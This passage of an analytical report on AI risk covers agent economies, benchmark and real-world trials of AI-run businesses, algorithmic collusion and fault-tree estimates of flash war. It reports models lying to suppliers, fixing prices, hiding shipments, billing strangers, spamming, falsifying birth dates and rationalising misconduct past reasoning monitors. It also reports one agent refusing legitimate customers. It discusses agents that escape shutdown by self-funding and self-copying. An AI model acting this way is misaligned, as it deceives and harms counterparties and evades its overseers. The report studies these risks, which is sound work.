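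Even secure ownership may not preserve people's share of the economy. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* responds to an essay predicting permanent inequality after AI takes over all labour. In that essay, everybody has equally good AI investment advisers and earns the same return, so their shares of wealth never change. Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that people could live off their capital in this way, but that this will not happen by default in a competitive AI economy.

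One problem is that the most valuable companies may not exist yet. Suppose people own every company in today's economy, and new companies in which they have no stake grow to nine times the size of today's economy. People's share falls to 10%, although nobody has taken anything from them. But if other people own the new companies, wealth only becomes more concentrated, as Davidson expects. People as a whole lose their share only if AI systems come to own property or control companies so completely that human shareholders cannot get their money out.

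Aligned advisers would help with the second problem, but perhaps not enough. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued that ordinary competition would force a race to the bottom even among people whose personal AI is perfectly aligned with them. Another defence of the paper imagines two teams of people and AI systems. One team tells its AI to gain as much power as possible, while the other adds that people must stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, its people have lost control. Critics asked why only one team should survive. That may be a reasonable assumption in war, but in trade smaller competitors often last for decades.

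Davidson also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with better information and more capable AI to help. This is a good reason not to panic over early signs, but people would have to act while they still had leverage, and a system could cross the threshold for closure without any obvious change in how companies behaved.

### Who would buy the output

Competition pushes companies to automate even if all of them would sell more by keeping their workers. A company that replaces its own staff saves their entire wages and loses only the small part of those wages that they spent on its products. A common objection is that companies cannot replace all their workers because nobody would be left to buy their products. Falling wages could cause a slump and slow automation down, but each company would still have this incentive to replace its own staff.

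In the long run, owners of capital and governments can do the buying, and companies can buy from each other. In the first input-output table above, every machine and unit of energy goes back into production, and the economy grows by 43% a period without households buying anything.

Somebody still has to want this growth. Most human owners would presumably spend some of their wealth, because they would never enjoy it if they reinvested everything forever. States might reinvest nearly everything because they fear their rivals. AI systems might do so if they controlled the money and had their own goals. Kulveit notes in the 2026 essay that economic models normally trace all spending back to human wants. If AI systems owned capital and pursued their own goals, their spending should count as consumption too.

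Providing for people would not slow such an economy much, because their fixed needs would become a smaller and smaller share of its output. Starting from 100 units of machines and 100 of energy, the system in the first table would grow about 35-fold in ten periods. If people took 10 units of each product every period, it would still grow about 27-fold, and it would never fall more than about 23% behind a system that gave them nothing. An autonomous economy could easily support everyone, so whether it did would depend on who had the power to make it do so.

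### What law and tax still control

For now, the law keeps people at the top of companies. AI systems generally cannot own property in their own name, and Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, requires every corporate director to be human. These rules ensure that somebody can be held accountable and has the authority to change course, but that person may still not understand what the company is doing, which is the problem Critch's board members face.

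Kulveit describes many property rights as rows in a database run by a state or company, backed ultimately by the state's ability to use force. If AI systems came to run the databases, the courts and the police, owners' claims would hold only as long as those systems enforced them.

Taxes could return a large part of an automated economy's income to people. In Critch's story, private digital currencies hide transactions from governments, and countries compete for companies by relaxing their rules. But factories, power stations and land are hard to hide or move. A government that could not follow an AI-run company's accounts could still tax the company's electricity use, as long as the government had accurate meters and could cut off the supply if the company didn't pay.

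People who live on government payments or investments are in a weaker position than people who can work. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but someone whose labour is worth almost nothing has no such fallback if the government cuts those payments or fails to protect their shares. Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument make this point in reply to Davidson. Property and taxation already depend on the state, but most people today could survive a failure of either by working.

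## How AI agents behave in markets and firms

An autonomous economy would need AI agents that can buy, sell, set prices and manage a business. Agents did all of these things in 2026, though mostly in simulations or for small sums of real money.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) classify the markets in which agents trade by origin and permeability. Origin is whether somebody planned the market, perhaps as a safe place to experiment, or it emerged as people adopted agents. Permeability is how freely events in the market affect the human economy, and the reverse. They expect a large and permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless something changes. At the extreme, that economy would just be the existing one with AI agents taking part.

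### How far a failure spreads

Suppose an agents' market loses $100 million. A fraction a of any loss there passes to the human economy, and a fraction b of any loss in the human economy passes back. Adding up all the rounds, people lose:

$100 million × a / (1 − ab)

People lose about $10 million if a and b are both 0.1, and about $474 million if both are 0.9. The second figure is larger than the original loss because the damage keeps crossing the boundary. Making the boundary nine times as permeable multiplies people's losses by about 47. These numbers are invented, but something similar happened in the Flash Crash, when a fall in one futures contract spread to thousands of trades in individual shares.

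A market of AI agents completely sealed off from the outside economy would be safe, but nobody outside could benefit from it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents a separate currency, with rules on exchanging it for ordinary money, so that trouble in very fast trading would not immediately affect people's bank accounts. But no single company or government controls how open such a market is. If one exchange converts the agents' currency freely, limits at other exchanges are much less effective.

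### Agents that shop for people

Researchers can study AI agents safely in a simulated market. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Microsoft built, where AI assistants order food or hire contractors for imaginary customers and other agents answer for imaginary businesses. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. An assistant might, for example, have to find crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It searches, asks restaurants questions, receives offers and pays for one.

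The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The value is twice the average price of the items. If flautas usually cost $11, a correct order at $10 scores 22 − 10 = 12, while a $9 order from a restaurant without the required live music scores 0 − 9 = −9.

When assistants received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility. With an ordinary search tool, the commercial models did better than a shopper who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and checks nothing else. But when a search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses,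 however many they found.

The assistants also tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. If this bias carries over to real markets, a restaurant may gain more from answering instantly than from cooking better, and only software can answer instantly. Sellers would then have to automate because buyers were using AI assistants, even if no customer cared about speed.

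Bansal and colleagues think the harm from extra choice may come partly from how they designed the market. The models they tested are also more than a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more thoroughly.

Some people will have better AI assistants than others. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study by Zhu and colleagues in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. They think this could lead to "high-frequency negotiation", with assistants constantly haggling over small things because anyone whose assistant haggled less would get a worse deal. Households would then face the same pressure to delegate as firms and armies.

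### A simulated year of vending

Running a business requires an agent to stay on task for much longer than making a single purchase does. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested this by having language models run a simulated vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs. In these, the models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or fell into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered.

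Petersson co-founded Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in business. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version of the test, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It finds suppliers online, haggles with them by email, restocks the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

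The results below come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which also describes how the models behaved. The company counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
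| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Fixed prices in every game against rivals |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

Hendrycks argues that deception will spread because it helps AI systems compete. This table gives that argument little support, since the model that earned the most was honest. Some individual lies were profitable, however. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It told a new supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price.

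Dishonesty could also spread even if it isn't why a model succeeds. A year of GPT-6 Astra costs $810 in fees to its developer, while a year of GPT-6 Sol costs $104 and earns 93% as much. A firm that chose GPT-6 Sol to save money would also get a model that lies to suppliers, and the firm might never find out.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 found ways to rationalise its misconduct. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning could miss such misconduct if it looks only for openly stated bad intentions.

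### Real customers

Agents have done much worse with real money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 businesses that three models started, all of which lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the trial. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each opened five businesses on 30 November with $1,000 apiece, a bank account, a debit card and a web browser. Together the businesses made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models.

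GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent little. It interpreted a 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including one looking for a Santa actor, even though an actor was available in time. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly energy-permit reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes, but it spent so heavily on advertising that it lost $203 per business.

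Fable would have nearly broken even if it had turned about 4% of advertising clicks into sales, as a typical business run by people does, instead of 1.7%. Its five businesses took in $698 and spent about $1,711, a loss of $1,013. At a 4% rate, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, assuming that the extra orders cost nothing to fill. Few human start-ups make a profit in their first 77 hours, and the trial had no human competitors for comparison.

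Vending-Bench 2 is easier in one important way, because the machine comes with a location and passing customers. The real businesses had to find their own, and they also needed a legal identity. Fable refused to enter a false birth date on a sign-up form, while Gemini twice made one up. GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. An AI-run firm therefore still has to put a person's name on many of its accounts or give false information.

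In an earlier trial with fewer rules, AI agents behaved worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had any revenue. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that providers blocked it, so it switched to billing strangers a total of $12,431 through a payment service. Bottleneck Labs immediately cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them. Muse was idle for more than 40 hours in a row.

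Andon Labs had banned unsolicited messages, which probably explains part of the difference. The two trials also used different models, so they cannot show how much the rules helped.

Longer trials have given mixed results. In 2025 Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, an experiment it called Project Vend. The shop lost money, partly because Claude gave discounts too readily and sold metal cubes at a loss. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the idea grew into AI-run stores and cafés within a year.

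One of them is a café in Stockholm, where Andon Labs signed the lease and gave an agent named Mona the budget and control of operations. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave an enthusiastic account after two weeks. An AI-run store in San Francisco fared worse. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a report that the store had no customers and was losing money fast. The article also mentions an AI-run vending machine that went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock. Curiosity probably helped the café, but would fade if such cafés became common.

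### Price-fixing

Competition reduces sellers' earnings. When GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 ran vending machines at the same location in Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of the test, their balances were 12% to 27% lower than when each ran alone. Forming a cartel is one way for sellers to recover that money.

In an earlier set of simulated vending games, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to fix prices with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. The agents could email each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch article that Reece (2026) quotes.

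Sol's move shows why cartels are fragile. At $2.15, each seller makes 65 cents a bottle on a third of the sales. A seller that undercuts the others by a cent takes every sale and makes 64 cents a bottle, so its profit almost triples. The others can respond with a price war that eliminates everyone's profit. If they notice within a day, a two-day war cancels what the cheat gained. If they take ten days to notice, the war has to last twenty. Fast pricing software therefore makes a cartel more stable, because a seller gains little from a price cut that its rivals match within minutes.

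In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs could learn to collude in a simulated market without being instructed to and without any way to communicate. The programs repeatedly set prices against each other and settled well above the competitive price. They also learned to punish price cuts temporarily. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old level.

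The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that in markets with two stations, profit margins did not change when only one station adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. The researchers had to infer adoption dates from changes in how each station set prices, which makes the figure less certain. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if the software merely helped each station run more efficiently.

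Language models can reach high prices in similar ways. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents running on language models quickly reached high prices in simulated markets, and that harmless-looking changes to their instructions affected how high prices went. Other models have colluded openly. Futurism reported that a Claude model formed a cartel in the vending simulation, raised the price of bottled water to $3 and congratulated itself. It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers.

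Not all capable models collude. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games, but Andon Labs found that its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Developers can apparently remove this tendency between versions, although Opus 5.5 played only four games, against rivals that did not collude either. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers, so whatever stopped it from fixing prices did not make it honest in general.

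Open agreements are also easier to police. Competition law generally forbids sellers from agreeing on prices, and emails like Sol's would be evidence of an agreement. Two programs that only watch each other's prices leave no such evidence, even though customers pay just as much.

### Sharing a lake

Agents that can fix prices together may still find it harder to cooperate when people want them to, for instance in sharing a resource that can run out. GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, tested this with five language-model agents fishing the same simulated lake. The lake held at most 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month doubled, up to that limit.

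The five could take 10 tonnes each every month forever, because the remaining 50 tonnes would grow back to 100. If each took 12 tonnes instead, the lake would recover to only 80 tonnes after the first month and 40 after the second, because having fewer fish left each month also reduces regrowth. In the third month there would be too few fish for everyone's catch.

In games of this type, even the best model kept the resource going for the full twelve months in less than 54% of runs. Most models did far worse. Talking to each other helped the agents cooperate.

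The models tested in GovSim are now more than two years old. Current models should easily calculate how much each agent can take without depleting the shared resource, but an agent that calculates this limit must still rely on four others to stay within it. The vending arena can't replace this test because its agents have no common stock to use up, although they can ruin each other's profits.

### What agents actually pay

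Agents that bought mainly from each other would leave a record of their payments. The most widely used system designed for such payments, x402, lets an agent pay a website in a stablecoin, a digital token worth one dollar. The agent requests data, the website replies with a price, and the agent signs an authorisation. An intermediary then records the payment on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and covers the transaction fee.

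Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million x402 payments on the blockchain Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total, or about 32 cents each. These figures are weak evidence that a machine economy has arrived, because about 21% of the payments were fictitious, with the money returning to where it started, and another 64% moved between linked accounts. Intermediaries cover the fees, so a company can make its service look popular almost for free. Ling and colleagues calculate that someone could reproduce the entire count for about $356,000 in fees.

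Up to $20.3 million of the payments may have been real trade, but the researchers could trace only $187,861, or about $670 a day, to a service they could name. Some payments between linked accounts may be a platform's ordinary bookkeeping rather than an attempt to mislead, but they still do not show that anyone outside the platform bought anything.

*Hardening x402* (2026) repeats a larger estimate of $600 million a year. Ling and colleagues found payments on the blockchains Base and Solana that come to about $69 million a year, including fictitious ones. The larger estimate may have counted other transfers, since Ling and colleagues would have reached $772 million if they had included every transfer on Base with the same technical marker.

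Neither figure covers agents that pay by card or bank transfer. A blockchain also does not record whether an AI agent, an ordinary script or a person made a payment. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence of Autonomous* summarises a survey of more than 1,900 crypto projects, in which most platforms that advertised AI agents showed no clear sign of autonomous trading, although investors valued their tokens at over $3 billion in total.

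### Agents that pay their own way

An agent that held its own money could in principle rent computers and keep running even if its owner wanted it to stop. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that agents which acquire and spend their own resources are a new class of AI system. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) discuss the most worrying version of such agents, which they call "unstoppable autonomous agents". Their review, announced by the University of Bern (2026), comes from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a group of university and industry researchers.

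Somebody could deliberately release an AI agent to operate outside human control, or an ordinary agent could escape and copy itself. Cryptocurrency would help it because anyone can open an account without identification, and nobody can reverse a payment. The operator of an ordinary platform can suspend an agent that misbehaves, but a decentralised network has no operator to do this, and an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm.

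Whether the agent survives depends on its income. Suppose it has $100 and costs $10 a day to run. If it earns $9 a day, it runs out of money after 100 days. If it earns $11, it has an extra $100 by then and can pay for a copy of itself. The copy can do the same, so the population grows.

In the vending simulation, GPT-6 Sol's profit was over 100 times its fees. In the Bottleneck Labs trial, however, each agent cost about $133 a day to run and earned nothing, so its $300 would have lasted just over two days if it had paid its own running costs. Copying themselves to outside servers is another obstacle for agents. Allen and colleagues cite two studies on this. Pan and colleagues found that existing models could copy themselves on the same machine. Black and colleagues found that models could do many of the steps needed to spread to outside servers but not the whole task, and that they struggled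 particularly with identity checks.

Calling an agent "unstoppable" is also an overstatement if it depends on stablecoins. Circle and Tether, which issue the two largest stablecoins, can freeze tokens and have done so to enforce sanctions. A company that rents out servers can switch them off. To do either, a company would first have to identify the agent's account among millions of others, and an agent with several accounts could survive losing one.

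Allen and colleagues therefore want limits built in beforehand, such as spending caps and circuit breakers that suspend an agent's permissions when it spends unusually fast. Marino (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency*, also proposes kill switches for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). These measures protect mainly against accidents, because an owner who wants an unstoppable agent would leave them out.

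US rules on moving money also leave a gap, because they apply mostly to businesses that exchange cryptocurrency for dollars. An agent that earned and spent only cryptocurrency might never deal with one of them, and if no person directed its payments, it is unclear whom a regulator could hold responsible.

### From simulation to the real economy

Agents have shown some of the misconduct in the autonomous economy story before the business skill that the story requires.

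| Behaviour | In simulations | In real markets |
|---|---|---|
| Buying and selling without approval for each deal | Yes | Yes, for small sums |
| Deceiving others for profit | Yes | Attempted, with fake invoices that earned nothing |
| Keeping prices high together | Yes | Probably by petrol stations' software, not shown for language models |
| Running a business profitably | Yes, for a simulated year | Not in the two multi-model trials, which lasted about three days each |
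| Earning enough to pay for their own computing | Yes, if simulated profit counts | No documented case |
| Copying themselves to outside servers unaided | Only some of the steps | No documented case |
| Trading mainly with other AI-run firms | Only where researchers set up the market that way | No documented case |

Some of the missing behaviours are closer than others. Fable's advertising results suggest that a small online business could become profitable with modest improvements. Better agents would not be enough for trade among AI-run firms, because each firm would also need something to sell that other AI-run firms wanted to buy. So far, most services listed for x402 have few customers of any kind. Of the 811 recipients behind the listings on Base, only 249 had ever earned at least $10.

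## How the parts combine into each scenario

A flash war or an autonomous economy would require several mechanisms to operate together. Engineers who study accidents with many causes often draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts from one unwanted outcome and traces back to its possible causes. According to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), Bell Laboratories introduced the method in 1962 to assess the safety of a missile launch control system.

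### AND and OR

*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA's guide to the method, uses the example of a pipe with two valves. The outcome at the top of the tree is called the "top event". If the top event is that no water arrives, the causes meet at an OR gate, because it only takes the source running dry or either valve sticking shut. If the top event is that water arrives when it shouldn't, the causes meet at an AND gate, because the source has to release the water and both valves have to let it through. If each fault has an independent 1% chance, the probability is about 3% for the first top event and one in a million for the second.

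The causal chain is the same in both cases, so the probability depends heavily on how the top event is defined. "Machines fight a war that no person chose" is much less likely than "machines start a clash that leads to war", which includes wars that frightened leaders choose after the first losses. The tree below uses the first, stricter definition.

Researchers have drawn such trees for AI before. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) puts a catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI at the top and events such as an attempt to build a self-improving system further down.

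### A tree for the flash war

A flash war requires every row of this table to hold (AND), but a row holds if any one entry in its middle column does (OR).

| Condition | Ways to meet it | Also in the economy tree? |
|---|---|---|
| Something looks like an attack | Sensor error; misread manoeuvre; hacked warning system; cyberattack blamed on the wrong state | No |
| One side's machines strike | A machine has authority to retaliate; an officer approves whatever the screen shows | Yes, as delegation |
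| The other side's machines answer | The same two ways | Yes, as delegation |
| The exchange grows | Each response provokes a stronger one; a small loss sets off a larger plan made in advance | Yes, as a feedback loop |
| Nobody halts it | Too little time to understand it; weapons that nobody can recall; an enemy who doesn't believe it was an accident | Yes, but over years |

The story by Hendrycks and colleagues follows one route through this tree, from a sensor error to machines with authority to retaliate. They also describe how a war could start in cyberspace. A 2014 leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a system to detect and block cyberattacks automatically, which might later have been able to strike back by itself. AI could also help attackers hide their identity, so a state might retaliate against the wrong country.

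Perfect sensors would therefore not prevent a flash war, because the first row has three other entries. Ensuring that no machine can strike without a person's considered approval would prevent one, because that removes a whole row.

### An estimate with invented numbers

The tree can be turned into a rough calculation. Every number here is invented. Suppose that:

- 20 ambiguous alerts occur each year;
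- an alert has a 0.05 chance of causing an automatic response;
- the other side's machines answer that response with a chance of 0.3;
- the exchange then has a 0.1 chance of growing without anyone halting it, which combines the last two rows of the tree.

The expected number of flash wars per year is:

20 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03

At that rate, the chance of at least one event within ten years is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%. Halving any of the four inputs lowers it to 14%. Some inputs are harder to guess than others, so the next table shows the effect of varying one at a time across a defensible range.

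| Input | Low and high guess | Ten-year chance |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per year | 5 to 50 | 7% to 53% |
| Automatic response | 0.01 to 0.2 | 6% to 70% |
| Automatic answer | 0.1 to 0.6 | 10% to 45% |
| Failure to halt | 0.02 to 0.5 | 6% to 78% |

The ten-year chance of a flash war is 0.1% when all four inputs are at their low values, and a flash war is almost certain within a couple of years when all four are at their high values. Because this range is so wide, the 26% figure is worthless as a forecast, though it is useful for comparing safeguards.

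The number of alerts depends on which level of alarm is counted. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a fault tree for a nuclear launch by the United States or Russia in response to a false alarm. They used US records from 1977 to 1983, when the lowest level of alarm occurred between 43 and 255 times a year. The next level, which required confirmation from a second type of sensor, occurred twice in some years and not at all in the others.

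Their average estimate was a 2% chance of such a launch per year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. The average is close to the invented figure of 0.03 only by coincidence, because human leaders decide whether to launch in their tree. The width of the range is more instructive, since the upper end is 350 times the lower end even though the model used real alarm records.

Barrett and colleagues also found that cutting the number of alarms reduced the estimated risk less than proportionally. They based the chance that a serious alarm would reach the president on how many earlier ones had not. If none of n alarms has reached the president, the average estimate for the next one is 1/(n + 2), which is 1/12 after ten alarms and 1/7 after five. Halving the number of alarms from ten to five therefore lowers the number of alarms multiplied by this chance by only 14%, because fewer alarms also provide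 less evidence that operators handle them well.

### Crises as a common cause

The calculation above multiplies averages, which is correct only if the conditions are independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a review based on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current AI risk models assume independence, usually without justification. Checking this assumption is laborious because five conditions form ten pairs that might be related, and ten conditions form 45.

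Suppose two conditions each have an average chance of 0.1 per year. Multiplying gives a joint chance of 0.01. But suppose one year in ten is a crisis, in which both chances rise to 0.55, while in other years both are 0.05. Each still averages 0.1, but the joint chance is now:

0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.0325

This is more than three times the first answer, and 93% of it comes from crisis years. The crisis is a common cause, like the corrupted data feed in the earlier example of ten agents. Multiplying the averages understates the joint chance by more as the number of conditions grows, and with three conditions like these it does so about 17-fold.

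The flash war estimate changes in the same way. The averages in this table match the earlier inputs.

| | Ordinary year | Crisis year (1 in 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic response | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Automatic answer | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Failure to halt | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| Expected flash wars from 20 alerts | 0.012 | 0.97 | 0.11 |

The ten-year chance rises from 26% to about 53%, although no average input has changed.

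A crisis could also make some conditions less likely. For example, senior officers might watch their automated systems more closely and halt an exchange sooner. If the second of the two chances above were 0.01 in crisis years and 0.11 in other years, the joint chance would be 0.0055, about half of what multiplying the averages gives.

The evidence on false alarms points towards greater danger, though. Barrett and colleagues assume that a crisis between the United States and Russia has roughly a 2.7% chance of starting in any year and lasts about three weeks. That averages only 14 hours of crisis a year, but those hours account for about half the risk in their model. One reason is that leaders in a crisis may have to decide before operators can rule out even a low-level alarm from a single type of sensor.

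Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that ignoring common causes can lead engineers to seriously underestimate the probability of the top event. Backup systems are especially vulnerable to common causes. For instance, contaminated fuel can disable all of a nuclear power plant's emergency generators. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Resolution of Generic Issue 145, Actions to Reduce Common-Cause Failures* (1999) calls whatever exposes several components to the same cause a "coupling factor".

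People can be coupled too. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Soviet submarine carried a nuclear torpedo that could be launched only if both the captain and the political officer consented. In the account by Hendrycks and colleagues, both did. They were out of radio contact, US depth charges were exploding nearby, and parts of the submarine had reached 140°F (60°C). The same conditions were wearing down both men, so their consents were not independent safeguards. The flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of launching the torpedo.

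In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett drew a separate tree for Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system. About once a year, an asteroid explodes in the atmosphere with the energy of at least 20 kilotons of TNT. One could trigger Perimeter by mistake only if it exploded near Moscow at about the time that communications with Russia's leaders failed, while the system was switched on, and the operator let the launch go ahead. This combination is less unlikely than it sounds, because the Russians would probably switch Perimeter on only in a crisis, when cyberattacks and heavy traffic are also most likely to disrupt communications.

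### A tree for the autonomous economy

The top event for this tree is that people can no longer redirect or stop production, and come to serious harm as a result.

| Condition | Ways to meet it | Also in the flash war tree? |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems make most decisions about production and trade | Firms that keep people in charge lose business; AI simply does the work better | Yes, as delegation |
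| People lose their power as workers | Machines can supply every essential input (closure); the remaining workers are easy to replace | No |
| People lose their power as owners and voters | Owners can't get their money out; governments live on taxes from AI-run firms; AI systems run the courts and police | No |
| Production stops serving people's needs | Competition spreads harmful traits; small departures from people's wishes add up | No |
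| Nobody reverses it | People depend on the machines too much; they have lost the skills; each state fears falling behind if it acts alone | Yes, but within minutes |

The second row shows that people could lose control without closure, because firms might still need some workers without those workers having any bargaining power. The third row reflects the objections of Christiano and Davidson, who doubt that competition alone would take control away from owners. In the milder ending of Hendrycks and colleagues, society still provides for everyone, so the condition in the fourth row is not met and people lose control without the harm.

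Putting a number on each row and multiplying works even less well here than for a flash war. This scenario has no trigger to count, so it has no equivalent of the 20 alerts a year. The conditions are also matters of degree. If "most decisions" means more than half, the first row changes from false to true as the share passes 50%, even though the economy has hardly changed.

A more serious problem is that the rows strengthen one another. As AI systems make more decisions, people get less practice and become less able to reverse the process, which gives them a reason to delegate more. A fault tree cannot contain a loop, so Stamatelatos and colleagues explain how to cut feedback loops before drawing the tree. Jackson and colleagues describe the same limitation in standard Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how some factors change the probability of others. A flash war also contains a loop,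 but it fits inside one row, "the exchange grows". In the autonomous economy the loops run between the rows, and cutting them would remove most of the explanation.

### Stocks and flows

A stock-and-flow description suits gradual change better. A stock is an amount that builds up or runs down, like the water in a bath, and a flow is the rate at which it does so.

Let the first stock be the share of economic decisions that machines make, starting from zero. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each year people hand over 10% of the decisions they still make and take back 8% of those they have delegated. The machines' share rises until the two flows balance, at about 56%.

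We can now add a second stock, people's skill at making these decisions, which starts at 100%. Each year, skill moves 5% of the way towards the share of decisions people still make. Less skilled people take back fewer decisions, so at half the original skill they take back 4% a year instead of 8%. The machines' share now has no balance point below 100%, so it keeps rising towards that level over many decades, though more and more slowly.

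For a long time, the two versions have almost the same level of delegation. After ten years, machines make 48% of decisions if people keep their skills and 49% if their skills fade. But in the second version, skill has already fallen to 87%. A government that tracked only delegation would learn very little about where the economy was heading. It would learn more by testing whether people could still do the work.

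The outcome also depends on whether people with full skill would take back decisions faster than they hand them over. If so, people would always keep some share of the decisions, even as their skills faded. If they took back 20% a year at full skill, for example, the machines' share would settle at half. No single event distinguishes an economy that settles from one that does not.

A fuller version would add stocks for ownership and for the share of essential jobs that robots can do. Jackson and colleagues mention agent-based modelling as an alternative, which simulates many individual actors responding to each other. Either approach can include feedback, but each additional relationship requires another number that nobody has measured.

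### How one scenario could feed the other

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the military and corporate races side by side, but the two could also drive each other. A country that expects to use up its drones and missiles within days needs factories that can replace them quickly. It might pay for robots in jobs where ordinary companies would keep human workers because they were cheaper. Military spending could then bring closure sooner than commercial competition would. The government would also be reluctant to slow down factories it relied on for defence while its rival kept expanding.

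Cheap automated production could in turn make an arms race worse by reducing the burden of arming, which keeps a race stable in Richardson's model. Fast growth could also make it harder to judge which country is stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such uncertainty could lead states to believe, wrongly, that they would gain from war.

Together these effects would link the two scenarios in a loop, with military rivalry speeding up automation and automation making the rivalry worse. The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured the strength of either effect. Rivalry and automation could also weaken each other. Countries whose automated industries supplied each other would lose more by fighting, and a short automated clash might frighten governments into restricting automation everywhere.

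### Safeguards that cut several branches

Some safeguards act on more than one row of a tree. If an agreement between two states to limit automatic retaliation halved both the chance of the first response and the chance of the answer, the basic ten-year estimate would fall from 26% to 7%. Halving only one of those chances would leave it at 14%.

Preventing crises affects several rows at once. In the version with one crisis year in ten, reducing that to one in twenty lowers the ten-year chance from 53% to about 35%, even if the weapons and code stay the same. An incidents agreement like the one Horowitz proposes might help prevent crises.

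Longer decision times also help, and a state can sometimes provide them alone. Barrett and colleagues modelled what would happen if the United States and Russia kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, giving leaders more time to recognise a false alarm. The median estimate of the annual risk fell from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries did this, and to 0.5% if only one did, though the other country would have to believe that the submarines had moved.

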